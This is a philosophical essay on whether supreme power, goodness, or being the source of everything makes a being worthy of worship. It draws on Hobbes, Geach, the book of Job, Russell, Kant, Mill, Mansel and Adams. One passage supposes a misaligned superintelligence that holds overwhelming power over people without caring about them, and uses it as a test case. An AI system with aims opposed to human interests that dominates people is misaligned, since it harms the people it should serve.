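# What Makes a Being Worthy of Worship, and Whether Overwhelming Power Does

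## Worship, reverence, and what it means for them to be fitting

Worship is an attitude of awe, reverence and praise toward something the worshipper considers higher than herself. People usually express it through acts such as kneeling, singing, praying or making a sacrifice. It is central to most religions, and monotheists generally hold that only God deserves it. Philosophers of religion ask which qualities, if any, would make a being worthy of worship.

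Suppose a being could do anything it liked with us. Caution toward it would be sensible, but whether it would merit anything more, such as respect, reverence or worship, depends partly on what these attitudes are. Philosophers have written surprisingly little about that. Bayne and Nagasawa (2006) remarked on the neglect of worship in *The grounds of worship*, and nearly twenty years later Segal and Lebens (2025), in *Worship*, still gave this neglect as a main motive for their research project on the subject.

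### What worship involves

Bayne and Nagasawa doubt that anyone can reduce worship to simpler notions, so they describe it through related ones. Unlike belief, which is always belief that something is the case, worship is directed at someone or something, which need not exist. Worshippers typically believe that the object is morally superior to them and more powerful in some respect, though this need only be a power they lack, not a power over them. Worship also involves feelings, among them awe, reverence and, in many traditions, love. *Worship and Love*, a 2025 article in the *Heythrop Journal*, suggests that a certain kind of love is integral to worship. Worship has an aesthetic side too, which Bayne and Nagasawa illustrate with the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams's remark that "the soul of worship is admiration". In the full sense, worship also seems to require seeing the object as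 holy or sacred, even if the worshipper has no concept of holiness.

It is hard to say which of these features are essential. Bayne and Nagasawa conclude that worship is roughly a cluster concept. Clear cases have most of the features, and the less a case resembles them, the less certain it is that the word applies. Devil worship is one uncertain case, since the devil's followers presumably do not think the devil morally better than they are. Either moral superiority is not part of the idea of worship, or devil "worship" is not strictly worship. Another is that of the Pythagoreans, who are said to have worshipped numbers. It is difficult to see how anyone could take toward a number, however mysterious and beautiful, the moral and emotional attitudes that ordinary worship involves. Bayne and Nagasawa suggest that strictly one can worship only agents, and that animists, who worship rocks and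 trees, regard them as agents of a kind.

The devil case also shows why we should ask separately whether a being can be worshipped and whether it deserves worship. If people can worship the devil, then it is possible to worship a wicked being, but it does not follow that a wicked being deserves worship.

Worship may include awe, but awe is not enough for worship, even when combined with terror and mystery. Awe is the response to something vast that strains one's understanding, and it may be admiring or fearful. Rachels, in *God and Moral Autonomy*, objects to the common view that to worship is to bow down before something awesome and mysterious. A performance of *King Lear*, an eclipse, or an earthquake can fill people with awe, but nobody worships them. The Black Death was terrifying and mysterious, and people had no inclination to worship that either.

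Fear, unlike worship, requires only that its object seem dangerous, and one can fear what one despises. Admiration requires some excellence in its object but no humility in the admirer, who may admire an equal or a pupil. Two people can love or respect each other, but as Rachels points out, they cannot worship each other unless at least one of them is mistaken about their standing. This is because the worshipper assumes her own inferiority, and two people cannot each be inferior to the other. Because of this assumed inferiority, worship also requires humility, which love and respect do not. Veneration, the honour that many believers give to saints and angels, is the hardest of these attitudes to distinguish from worship, a task that Bayne and Nagasawa find extremely difficult.

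Rachels's own account starts from ritual. When an English monarch invests a prince, the prince kneels, the monarch places a crown on his head, and he swears loyalty. The monarch could break an egg into his palm instead, and he would still become a prince as long as everyone understood the convention. The point of the ceremony is that he accepts a role, with its rights and duties. Rachels thinks that in hymns and the Mass, the worshipper likewise accepts the role of a child of God, which then governs the rest of her life. He goes on to argue that no being could deserve this, because the role would require the worshipper to give up her moral autonomy. His account of worship suits the worship of a creator and lawgiver better than it suits an animist's worship of a tree, where the looser cluster view has the advantage.

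### Reverence as a sense of human limits

Reverence is deep respect joined with humility. It is part of worship, but one can have it without worshipping. The fullest recent treatment is *Reverence: Renewing a Forgotten Virtue* (2001), by the classicist and philosopher Paul Woodruff. Woodruff treats reverence as a virtue comparable to courage, a trained capacity to feel awe, respect and shame when these are the right feelings to have. The Christian Science Monitor's *A portrait of reverence* reports that, for Woodruff, we feel respect toward other people, shame at our own failings, and awe usually before something transcendent. Woodruff thinks reverence begins in an understanding of human limitations. In the television interview *Paul Woodruff on Reverence* (Bill Moyers Journal, 2010), Woodruff agreed that reverence differs from the worship of God. Woodruff said that Oedipus and the other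 tyrants of Greek tragedy come to grief because they fail to realise that they are not gods, not because they sacrifice too few animals.

In *Reverence*, a review of Woodruff's book of the same name, Quinn (2002) explains that, for Woodruff, a reverent person must believe in something that meets at least one of four conditions: humans cannot change or control it, human experts do not fully understand it, humans did not create it, or it is transcendent. It need not be divine, fearsome or perfect. Eldridge (2004), in *Review of "Reverence"*, quotes a stricter line from the same book, that true reverence "cannot be for anything that we humans make or control". This would rule out something that people had built but could no longer control, even though it would meet the first of the four conditions.

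Eldridge mainly complains that Woodruff says too little about which objects merit reverence. Environmentalists revere an old forest, and the townspeople who live by logging revere their settled way of life. Woodruff advises each side to appreciate the other's reverence, but that does not settle whether to cut the trees. Quinn reports that Woodruff does consider ideals such as truth and justice worthy of reverence, and mere custom never worthy of it. This distinction would help with some disputes, though the townspeople could reply that their way of life is more than a custom. Quinn would also distinguish religious awe, which responds to the holy, from aesthetic awe, which responds to the sublime. On Quinn's view, someone with no religious beliefs can properly revere the Grand Canyon.

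In the interview, Woodruff described reverence as the virtue that protects the most helpless people from the most powerful. A soldier who kills a prisoner fails in reverence, and so does a ruler who refuses to hear a suppliant. Woodruff treats power as placing a demand on whoever holds it rather than entitling them to other people's reverence.

### When an attitude fits its object

Woodruff's phrase "the right feelings to have" is ambiguous because a feeling can be right in more than one way. An attitude is fitting when its object has the qualities the attitude presents it as having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* expresses the same idea in terms of merit, so a response is fitting if its object is worthy of it. A being is therefore worthy of worship if it has qualities that make worship fitting.

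Something can cause a response without making it fitting. On the theory that the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson defend in *Rational Sentimentalism*, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, something is fearsome if it merits fear, not simply if it frightens people. Whether an emotion is fitting is also a separate question from whether it is good or useful to feel. In their best-known example, from 2000, a rich and generous but touchy friend will cut back his gifts if he suspects you of envying his possessions. That gives you a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable. You might also think it mean to resent a friend's luck, but that doesn't affect whether the luck is enviable. The "moralistic fallacy", as D'Arms and Jacobson call it, is to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it.

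The reverse mistake, inferring that an attitude is fitting because one has a strong reason to hold it, matters more for worship. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) discusses a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp in which an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. The threat is a strong reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is still worthless. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, because it favours an attitude without showing that its object deserves it. One possible explanation of the difference is that a reason of the wrong kind comes from a fact about the attitude rather than a fact about its object. Here, the fact is that preferring the mud would spare you pain.

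Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen then alter the case so that this explanation fails. Their demon threatens to punish us severely unless we admire him. The reason to admire him now comes from a feature of the demon himself, his disposition to punish those who refuse, but he is still not admirable in any way.

Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard hold that the demon's threat gives us no reason to admire him, only a reason to want to admire him or to try to. Parfit compares a man who knows that he will be tortured tomorrow. The man might be better off if he wanted the torture, since he could then look forward to it, but the desire would still be irrational. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree. They argue that useful effects give us reasons to act, and that it is hard to see why they should not also give us reasons for attitudes. On their view the threat is a reason to admire the demon, but one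 of the wrong kind. Both sides agree that the threat does not make him admirable, but philosophers have yet to agree on a general test that separates the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some of them therefore take fittingness as basic, an approach that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, among others, find uninformative.

Fear of the demon is fitting because he is dangerous. Likewise, the being that can do anything it likes with us may merit fear if it is disposed to harm us. Its threats may also give us excellent reasons to try to admire or worship it without making it worthy of either. Power could still be relevant to worship, since someone could hold that immense power is an excellence in its own right and merits worship whether or not its holder threatens anybody.

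### Worship for safety or for happiness

The same distinction applies to what Bayne and Nagasawa call the prudential account, on which we ought to worship God because it is in our interest. On the "big stick" version, one of two they consider, failing to worship God is a sin, and sin is punishable by death. Bayne and Nagasawa reply that this does not explain how worship is connected to our wellbeing. If God is just, something must justify punishing people who do not worship, and the punishment cannot justify itself. A God whose only claim to worship was the penalty would be in the same position as the demon.

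The other version is more attractive. It compares worship to eating well, exercising and developing one's mind. On this view, God designed us for worship, and we find true happiness only in it. Augustine wrote that our hearts are restless until they rest in God. Bayne and Nagasawa grant that people may need to worship something, but they doubt that the account can show that it must be God. They also think that worshipping for the sake of one's own fulfilment is the wrong motive. If I have offended Sarah, I may well feel better once I apologise, but I should apologise to mend things with her, not to improve my mood.

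A believer could answer that worship fulfils us because God is worthy of it, just as friendship with a good person is rewarding because the person is good. That may be so, but if God's worthiness explains the benefit, the believer still has to say what makes God worthy.

### What theists claim about worshipping God

Bayne and Nagasawa distinguish three claims that believers tend to conflate. The reasonableness thesis is that it is necessarily reasonable for us to worship God. The obligation thesis is that we are necessarily obligated to worship God. The uniqueness thesis is that only God is an appropriate object of worship.

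The claim that worshipping God is reasonable (the reasonableness thesis) does not entail that it is obligatory (the obligation thesis). It is reasonable to admire Michelangelo's *David*, but someone who agrees and still declines to admire it breaks no duty. The same is true of love, respect and awe, and Bayne and Nagasawa see nothing in the concept of worship that makes it an exception. Many believers want the stronger claim, but they need a separate argument for it. Richard Swinburne calls worship obligatory, as the proper response of respect by man to his creator, and believers who identify sin with a failure to worship God seem to need the obligation thesis too.

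Both theses differ slightly from the claim that worship is fitting. "Reasonable" can mean prudent, and it may be prudent to worship a tyrant. A threat might even mean that one ought to do so, all things considered. The claim that a being is worthy of worship is narrower, because only the being's own merits count toward it.

The uniqueness thesis has to account for people who worship saints, children who worship an older brother, and fans who worship a film star. Bayne and Nagasawa offer the believer two replies. One is that these are not full cases of worship and we use the word by analogy. The believer then has to say what distinguishes full worship from these cases, and Bayne and Nagasawa have seen no satisfactory answer. The other reply is that worship comes in degrees and lesser beings may receive some, provided it remains subservient to the worship of God. They suspect that most theists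 would be reluctant to accept this. The thesis also restricts what could make God worthy of worship. If a quality is enough by itself to merit worship, any other being that has it, or came to have it, would merit worship too.

### Attitude or act

So far the discussion has treated worship mainly as an attitude. Salinger (2025), in *The Metaethics of Worship*, argues that the standards for judging worship depend on whether it is primarily an attitude or an action. If kneeling to the demon will save your family, you have a good reason to kneel, even if you think no better of him. But admiring the demon means seeing him as having an excellence that he lacks. The distinction also matters to whether worship can be a duty. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, the philosopher A. C. Ewing resisted describing what emotions should be in terms of moral duty because he thought emotions are largely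 involuntary. If Ewing was right, a duty to worship makes better sense as a duty to perform certain acts than as a duty to feel awe or love.

The two are not always easy to keep apart. Hazony (2021), in *Worship*, defines worship as a ritual that shapes a person until she acquires the attitude considered appropriate toward a superior such as God, and rejects the assumption that it is a single attitude found everywhere. On this reading, bowing down in the Hebrew Bible forms the worshipper into a loyal servant of God as king. If the ritual works as Hazony describes, someone who kneels every day only to stay safe may eventually acquire the attitude, and it would then matter whether the object deserved it as well as whether the kneeling was prudent.

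### The rival views and a test case

A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would be misaligned if its aims differed from those its makers intended or from human interests. A misaligned superintelligence might have overwhelming power over people without caring about them, which makes it a useful test case for theories of worship.

Some philosophers and believers hold that supreme power is enough to make a being worthy of worship. Others think that only goodness can, so a wicked god would deserve no worship however powerful it was. Still others appeal to an excellence or holiness that goes beyond morality. Another tradition bases worship on what a being has done for us, above all in creating us, and treats it as something close to a debt of gratitude. Rachels argues that no being could be worthy of worship, because worship would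 require us to surrender our moral autonomy. Kant regarded kneeling and grovelling, even to express reverence for heavenly things, as contrary to human dignity. Disagreements also cut across these positions about whether a being can command worship or produce it in us by its own power, and whether the awe a being inspires, or the good lives its worshippers lead, is evidence that it deserves worship.

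## The view that supreme power is enough

Worshippers address God as almighty, lord and king, and they bow as subjects used to bow to rulers. Someone who thinks power alone merits worship can take these practices at face value. We already admire great strength, skill and intelligence for their own sake, even in people we dislike, and unlimited power would surpass all of these. Its holder would also stand above us in a way that no human ruler does, and to worship is partly to acknowledge a lower standing. This argument does not rely on any threat, so the case of the demon who punishes those who fail to admire him does not refute it.

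Few philosophers have argued that supreme power alone makes a being worthy of worship. Thomas Hobbes and Peter Geach come closest, but both argue mainly about why we should obey God, and showing that we should also worship God takes a further argument.

### Hobbes on irresistible power

In "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that God's right to rule and punish people comes from his irresistible power, not from any gratitude they owe him for creating them. The right belongs to God, Hobbes writes, "not as Creator and gracious, but as omnipotent".

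Hobbes's argument depends on his account of life without government, in which everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. Nobody is strong enough to enforce that right, so the result is war, and for their own safety people agree to give it up and set up a sovereign. A man whom nobody could resist would have had no reason to join the agreement, because he could have ruled and defended both himself and everyone else as he saw fit. On this account, everyone starts with the right to rule and only an irresistible being never has a reason to give it up, so God's power explains why he keeps the right, not how he got it.

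A right of this kind is a liberty, which means that whoever has it does no wrong by using it. If God's right is a liberty, God wrongs nobody by ruling us, but a being can be free to rule us without deserving any admiration for it.

Hobbes gives power a smaller role in his account of worship. He defines honour as an inward opinion of someone's power and goodness, and worship as the outward signs of that opinion. People love and praise God for his goodness, he says, and feel hope and fear because of his power. He complains that philosophers who imagine God at ease, with no care for mankind, take away God's honour, because they take away people's love and fear of him. On Hobbes's principles, a god with unlimited power but no interest in us would lose this honour, though it might keep the right to rule.

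Hobbes thinks, however, that natural reason can tell us almost nothing about what God is like, so he takes calling God good or just as a way to show how much we admire him and how ready we are to obey, rather than as a description of him. He also says that the rules of worship are those by which it is rational for the weak to honour the strong, in hope of benefit, for fear of harm, or in thanks for past help. Hope and fear of this sort are reasons to behave worshipfully, but they do not show that God is worthy of worship.

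### God's answer to Job

Hobbes's main biblical evidence is the book of Job. Job is a righteous man who loses his children, his wealth and his health after God allows the Satan, a member of the heavenly court, to test him. His friends insist that he must have sinned, but Job denies it and demands that God state the charge against him.

In chapters 38 to 41, God answers Job out of a whirlwind, without mentioning a charge or the test. He asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and whether Job can command the dawn, bind the Pleiades or send out lightning. He describes the wild donkey, the ostrich and the warhorse. Job replies that he is of small account and will say no more. God then asks whether Job would condemn God to justify himself, and whether Job has an arm like God's. He also describes two monsters, Behemoth and Leviathan, that no human can master.

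Hobbes thinks this settles the question. God confirms that Job is innocent, corrects the friends' belief that suffering proves sin, and justifies Job's suffering by his power alone. The philosopher Bertrand Russell understood God's speeches in much the same way and found them repugnant. In *A Free Man's Worship* (1903), he complains that God makes a show of power and knowledge but gives no hint of goodness.

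Both of them leave out that God also speaks of sending rain to deserts where nobody lives, and of finding food for young lions and ravens. Some readers therefore think he is showing Job a world he cares for, though not mainly for the sake of human beings. And his opening question is about making the earth, which is more than being strong enough to do as one likes with it.

The meaning of Job's concession is just as uncertain. He grants that God can do everything and that he himself has spoken of things he did not understand. In the familiar English translations, he then despises himself and repents in dust and ashes. But the Hebrew verb translated as "despise" has no object in this verse, and the one translated as "repent" can also mean to change one's mind or to be comforted. So some translators have Job withdraw his complaint without confessing any sin, and others have him give up his mourning.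 A few think he is rejecting God's answer in disgust. In the next verse, God tells one of the friends that they, unlike Job, have not spoken rightly of him. If that includes Job's complaints, God does not treat his own power as having refuted them.

### Geach's defence of power-worship

In *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969), the English Catholic philosopher Peter Geach begins with a standard argument that God's commands make no difference to morality. If what God commands is wrong, his commanding it gives us no moral reason to do it, and if it is right, it would have been right anyway. Geach agrees that we can know some acts, such as lying, to be bad without knowing anything about God. We must know that lying is bad even to assess a supposed revelation, since a message from a god who may lie is worthless. But he argues that belief in God adds a reason never to do such acts, even to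 prevent a disaster.

Geach thinks that the only rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. A sense of duty alone is not enough, because a totalitarian regime can train people to feel that almost anything is their duty. His case for obeying God is therefore that defying an almighty God is insane, not that obedience is our supreme moral duty. He compares such defiance to trying to cheat a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and knows exactly what you are doing, and to an axe trying to cut the hand that swings it. He thinks disobeying for the sake of some greater good is equally hopeless, because goods and evils reach us only through God's providence.

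Geach expects critics to call this "plain power-worship", and he answers, "So it is". But he holds that worshipping the supreme power is wholly different from cringing before earthly powers. He argues that a tyrant can threaten us with every kind of suffering, but none of it can reach us except from God's hands, so the tyrant does not compete with God at all. People who fully understood this would fear God and nobody else. Geach's example is Eleazar, a scribe in the second book of Maccabees, who chose to die a martyr rather than break God's law.

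This gives Geach an advantage over the cruder view that power earns reverence in proportion to its amount. On that view tyrants would earn a good deal of reverence, whereas on Geach's they earn none. His comparison with Greek myth helps explain why. Geach says it made sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus because Zeus had not made him and had only limited power over him.

Geach also distinguishes the fear of God from servile fear, which stops people from doing wrong but leaves them wishing they could get away with it. Proper fear of God restrains even the wish. He calls it the beginning of wisdom but not the whole of it, since Christians can also love God as a father, though only by a gift of grace beyond natural reason. Like Hobbes, he denies that gratitude without fear of God's irresistible power is enough to justify unreserved obedience.

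### Holding power fixed and changing the aims

The simplest power view holds that being far stronger than someone is enough to merit that person's worship. "The Little People", an episode of the American television series *The Twilight Zone*, challenges this view. The episode first aired on 30 March 1962, according to The A.V. Club's *The Twilight Zone*. As Twilight Zone Vortex (2017) retells it, a space navigator named Peter Craig rules over tiny people on an asteroid. His companion Fletcher tells him that he is no god and has probably got them to believe in the Devil by now. Craig draws a weapon and makes Fletcher leave without him. Another ship then lands, whose crew tower over the landscape. Craig screams at them to go away, and one of them picks him up and accidentally crushes him.

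The philosopher Aaron Smuts (2009), in *The Little People*, reads the episode as an examination of what makes something worthy of worship. In Smuts's description of the story, being much stronger than others is not enough. Smuts then asks whether a far greater power, such as the power to create a universe, would be enough, and whether great power is even necessary.

If relative strength were enough, Craig would have deserved the little people's worship and owed worship to the giant who killed him by mistake. A defender can reply that only supreme power counts, and that Craig never had it. But Craig is also a bully, so it's unclear from the story whether his limited power or his bad character disqualifies him. To find out which matters, we can imagine a being with maximum power and change only its aims.

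Suppose a being can do whatever it chooses, knows our every thought, and is benevolent. It ends famines and plagues and takes each person's interests seriously. Gratitude and trust are fitting responses to it. Philosophers may disagree about whether worship is too, but a worshipper could at least cite its benevolence as a reason, as well as its power.

Now suppose the being has the same power but is indifferent to us. It rearranges planets for its own purposes and does not care whether people live or die as a result. Awe would still be appropriate, and it would be sensible to fear being in its way, but trust would not be appropriate, and neither would gratitude, even if its actions happened to help us. We might admire its abilities as we might admire a remarkable feat of engineering.

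Finally, suppose that it is cruel. Russell's essay opens with a story about such a creator. He has given the angels endless joy and has grown tired of their praise, so he decides that it would be more amusing to get undeserved praise from creatures he tortures. Human beings evolve, persuade themselves that the world has a good hidden purpose, and give up even the pleasures they could have in order to please him. When their worship is perfect, he destroys their world and decides to do it all again. He is as powerful as the benevolent being, and it is even more fitting to fear him, but he deserves none of the praise.

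If supreme power were enough to make a being worthy of worship, a supremely powerful being would be equally worthy whatever its aims, because its power would be the same. Most people will judge that it becomes less worthy as its aims get worse, and that a cruel being is not worthy at all. John Stuart Mill expressed this reaction when he refused to worship such a god.

A defender of power might answer that this judgement commits the moralistic fallacy, since worship might fit the cruel being even if it would be wrong to worship it. This reply has some force, because one can be appalled by a tyrant and still see that his power is immense. But the fitting response to the tyrant is awe, or admiration limited to his power. Worship normally praises its object as a whole, and much about the cruel being does not merit praise. The defender therefore has to maintain that people can worship in the full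 sense while thinking their god wicked. Bayne and Nagasawa leave open whether devil worshippers do this.

One might also deny that a supremely powerful being could be cruel. People are often cruel because they are afraid, resentful or bored, and a being with unlimited power and knowledge might never be any of these. If so, supreme power would guarantee goodness, and every supremely powerful being might be worthy of worship. But such a being could be worthy because of its goodness rather than its power.

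Power still matters, however. A benevolent being without power would be something like a kind neighbour, who deserves affection and respect but not worship.

### Submission without worship

Russell agrees with Geach that resistance can be futile. He did not believe in a creator, and the supreme power in his essay is nature, which he calls omnipotent but blind, and which will eventually destroy everything that people have made. He says we have to submit to it in our actions, and he even criticises Promethean defiance, because hatred of the world keeps our thoughts occupied with it. But he refuses to submit his judgement. A free person can bear what cannot be changed and still think that the power responsible deserves no praise, which the slave of power dare not think even in his heart. Russell would worship only the ideal of goodness that our own conscience creates. In 1929 he remarked that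 the essay depended on a more Platonic metaphysics than he then believed in, but the distinction between submitting in action and submitting in judgement does not require one.

This exposes a gap in Geach's argument. Even if defying God is insane, it does not follow that we should worship him, because we could resign ourselves to his power without admiring it. Geach might reply that our judgement depends on God as much as our actions do. He cites King Nebuchadnezzar, who learned that his wits held together to the end of a blasphemous sentence only by God's favour. But a judgement about God can be true even if God gave us the ability to make it. And Geach himself holds that we know lying is bad before we consult any revelation, and that we may use this knowledge to test revelations. It is hard to see why we could not also use it to assess the character of whoever sends them.

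The philosopher of religion D. Z. Phillips raises a different difficulty in *Senses and Sensibilities*. He says that someone who believes in God out of fear of punishment acts out of prudence and lacks religious faith. Phillips makes this point about belief in general, but it applies especially to Geach, who says openly that a reason to obey must appeal to something we want. Geach can answer that the fear he has in mind is more than caution because it removes even the wish to disobey. This may not be enough, since a man who stops wanting to rob banks because he has accepted that no robbery could succeed has not become honest, even though his desires have changed.

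Phillips also objected to a common way of thinking about God's power. *The Power of God* (2010), an article that defends him against the philosopher William Hasker, describes the error as treating God's power as the human ability to cause events, taken to its maximum. If God's power were of that sort, God would differ from a tyrant only in how much he could do. Geach wants God to differ from a tyrant in kind, so he has reason to agree with Phillips, but his comparison of God to a man who holds our mortgage suggests an ordinary agent with complete leverage over us.

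According to *D. Z. Phillips and Classical Theism*, Phillips himself thinks religion grows out of people's reactions to the world as they find it. One such reaction is to accept life as an unearned gift and learn to thank God for it. Phillips does not argue that anyone must react this way. His account keeps prudence out of faith, but it leaves unclear what, if anything, would make the reaction fitting.

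### Kant on fear and the sublime

Overwhelming power often produces a feeling like reverence, which a defender of the power view could cite as support. Kant explains the feeling differently in section 28 of *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He defines might as a power superior to great hindrances, and dominion as might that can also overcome the resistance of something that has might of its own. He calls nature "dynamically sublime" when we regard it as a might that has no dominion over us.

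Kant's examples include thunderclouds, volcanoes and hurricanes. We see that resisting them would be useless, but we can enjoy the sight only if we are safe, because people who are really afraid run away. The storm makes us aware that our bodies are helpless, but also that we can regard our property, our health and even our lives as small matters when our highest principles are at stake, and that nature's might cannot force us to abandon those principles. Kant concludes that, strictly speaking, this capacity in our own minds is what is sublime, and that we call the storm sublime only loosely.

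Kant sees that God is a difficulty for this theory. People picture God in the tempest and the earthquake, and it would be foolish and presumptuous to think our minds superior to his might, so prostration seems a more suitable response. Kant replies that a man who is afraid because he knows he has offended an irresistible and just will is in no state to admire God's greatness. Admiration requires calm reflection and free judgement, which are possible only once he is conscious that his own disposition is upright. The righteous man therefore fears God without being afraid of him. He knows that resistance would be hopeless, but this does not worry him because he does not expect to want to resist. Kant separates religion from superstition in the same way. Religion involves reverence and consists in a good life, while superstition is dread of an all-powerful being and produces only flattery and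 begging for favours.

Kant's righteous man and Geach's ideal believer both have no desire to disobey God, but for different reasons. Geach's believer has understood how powerful God is, while the righteous man's will already agrees with God's.

If Kant is right about the sublime, our reverence before great power is no evidence that power deserves it, because what we revere is our own moral capacity. This is hard to accept as a description of everyone's experience, since someone who watches a volcano from a safe distance may find it magnificent without thinking about moral principles. Kant holds that people without developed moral ideas find such sights merely terrifying, and he mentions a peasant from Savoy who called everyone who loved snowy mountains a fool. But the peasant may have understood the danger better than they did. Kant's point about fear is more secure, and it does not depend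 on the rest of his theory. People who are terrified of something are badly placed to judge whether it also deserves reverence.

### Strength or source

Geach combines two claims about God. He uses the comparison with the mortgage to illustrate that God is too strong for anyone to resist. The comparison with the axe illustrates his other claim, that everything depends on God, including the people who defy him and the tyrants who threaten them.

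A being could have irresistible strength without having made the world or keeping it in existence. Defying such a being would be futile, but not absurd like an axe's revolt against the hand that wields it. We would be in the position of Prometheus facing a stronger Zeus. The being's power would differ from a tyrant's only in amount, and Geach could no longer explain how worshipping it differs from cringing. A superintelligence could have at most this kind of power, since it would depend on the source of the world, if there is one, as much as we do.

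So Geach's case rests on God's being the source of everything, not on God's strength. This reading fits the distinction Geach draws in *Omnipotence* between "omnipotent", which suggests an ability to do everything, and "almighty", the word in the creeds, which suggests power over all things. Bayne and Nagasawa mention that believers could make a related point, that we depend on our parents and our society merely as causes, but on God as the ultimate ground of our being.

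But being the source of everything does not seem to be enough either. Russell's cruel creator made his creatures' whole world. If he also sustained them at every moment, and nothing happened to them except through him, defying him would be as senseless as Geach says, but he would still not deserve their praise. Geach's argument therefore supports only the claim that it makes no sense to fight a being on whom one's every act depends. To justify worship, a believer has to say something more about the source, perhaps that it is good or holy, or that we owe it thanks for making us.

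## The view that only goodness can be worshipped

Many philosophers and believers hold that no being deserves worship unless it is morally good, however powerful it is and whatever it has made. This makes goodness necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. Bayne and Nagasawa point out that most of us know people who are morally better than we are and see no duty to worship them.

One reason to accept the condition is that worshippers usually do more than praise their god. They try to follow and imitate it, and they want its purposes to succeed. Someone who took this attitude toward a cruel being would be supporting its cruelty.

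It is not entirely clear what "good" means here. Believers often say that God's goodness is beyond human understanding. If it could differ from ours so much that it included what we call cruelty, requiring goodness would not rule out any being. The Victorian philosophers Henry Mansel and John Stuart Mill disagreed on this point.

### Mansel and Mill

Mansel was an Oxford philosopher and clergyman. In *The Limits of Religious Thought*, a set of lectures from 1858, he argued that we have to think of God as a person, but we know what a person is only from our own case. Since we are limited and God is not, human personality cannot be an exact copy of God's, and God's goodness can only be analogous to ours. Mansel thought that experience supports this, because the innocent suffer for the crimes of the guilty and the wicked prosper. He believed that these facts are compatible with God's infinite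 goodness in some way we cannot see, but not if human goodness is the only model for God's goodness.

Mansel counted our moral judgements about God as one of three sources of evidence, along with the course of nature and revelation. When the three conflict, any of them may be mistaken. The stronger the other evidence that a religion comes from God, the more likely we are to be wrong in finding part of its teaching unworthy of him.

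Mill replied in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), a long attack on the Scottish philosopher whose ideas Mansel had applied to religion. He agreed that we cannot form an adequate conception of anything infinite, but he denied that this changes what kind of thing it is. People who say that infinite space is inconceivable do not suppose that it might turn out not to be space. In the same way, infinite goodness must still be goodness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

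1. We learn the words "good", "just" and "merciful" by applying them to people, and they have no other meaning for us.
2. If God has these same qualities in a higher degree, we know what we are saying when we praise him for them.
3. If God's goodness is different in kind, we do not know what quality we are praising. It might be one that we would condemn in a person.
4. We have no reason to venerate a quality when we do not know what it is.
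5. So anyone who praises God for goodness of this unknown kind is saying something without meaning it.
6. A threat can make people say the words, but it cannot make the praise sincere.

Mill says that if someone convinced him that such a being ruled the world, he would bear his fate as best he could. But he would not worship it or call it good, even if it could send him to hell for refusing.

He also answers Mansel's proposal that we weigh our moral judgement against revelation. We can trust a revelation only if we believe that God is truthful in the ordinary sense in which a good person is truthful. Evidence from revelation therefore relies on our ordinary idea of goodness and cannot outweigh it.

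Mill's argument is about honest praise, and it does not quite show that goodness is necessary for worship. Someone could admit that the being is not good and worship it for its power alone. To rule this out, Mill must also assume that worship includes praise for goodness, which someone who thinks power is enough would reject. His defiance also goes further than his argument requires. A person who called the being good only to escape hell would be lying under extreme duress, and many people would excuse that.

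### Whether goodness can be analogical

The best reply to Mill is that a word can apply differently to different things without losing its meaning. We call both dogs and friends loyal, for example, although a dog cannot keep a promise. Mansel gave a version of this reply in 1866. A father's duties differ from a son's, but we do not use "good" in two unrelated senses when we call one a good father and the other a good son. Mansel says a being's goodness depends on its nature and role, so we should expect a creator's goodness to differ from a creature's.

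These examples show that Mill's choice between "the same quality in a higher degree" and "an unknown quality" is incomplete. But Mill could accept them and still ask what God's goodness excludes. We understand what a good father is because we know some things he would not do. Mill is right that praising God as good is empty if divine goodness rules out nothing, but if it rules out, say, creating people in order to enjoy their pain, then calling God good tells us something about him, even if we cannot explain much of what he does.

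Mansel treats moral judgement as fallible evidence, which suggests that he thought it rules something out. But his account of divine justice suggests otherwise. God is just, he says, as a creator and governor with unlimited authority over all his creatures. This is close to Hobbes's view, and it is hard to see how anything such a governor did could count as unjust. A reviewer in The Spectator, who sided with neither man, complained in 1866 that on Mansel's view revelation mainly makes us aware of an impenetrable veil over the life of God.

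Divine goodness may differ from ours in another way too. The course notes *St. Thomas Aquinas, Summa Contra Gentiles I, chaps. 37-41 & 92-94* set out an argument that moral goodness consists in freely doing one's duty, which requires being able to act against it. If God is necessarily good, he cannot act against his duty, so he is not morally good in this sense and does not deserve the praise we give people for choosing good over evil. A believer can accept this without conceding much to Mansel, because we also admire people who are so kind that cruelty would never occur to them.

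### Adams on God as the Good

Robert Merrihew Adams offers a different explanation of how God's goodness could exceed our understanding without contradicting it. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he identifies God with the Good itself, which Plato had described as a Form, a perfect standard that exists apart from good things in the world. Adams holds that other things are good because they resemble God. His account concerns only the kind of goodness that deserves love or admiration, which he calls excellence. It includes beauty as well as virtue, but not mere usefulness.

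The theory relies on a distinction between what a word means and what it refers to. Adams (2002), in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, compares this to recent accounts of words for natural kinds. People could talk about water long before anyone knew that it was H2O, because they knew what role it played in their lives. Similarly, Adams thinks that anyone who can use the word "good" knows the role goodness plays, for example that it is something to love. They need not know what fills that role, which Adams thinks is resemblance to God. An atheist can therefore recognise good things while being wrong about what makes them good.

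On this theory, Mill is right that we learn the word "good" from ordinary cases, but those cases need not show us everything that goodness is. In *Responses*, Adams (2002) says that God's perfection exceeds our grasp "in a positive direction". He makes a comparison with saints. He thinks the interesting ones, such as Gandhi, expand our sense of what goodness can be despite their serious faults, though people often imagine that saints hardly ever do anything wrong.

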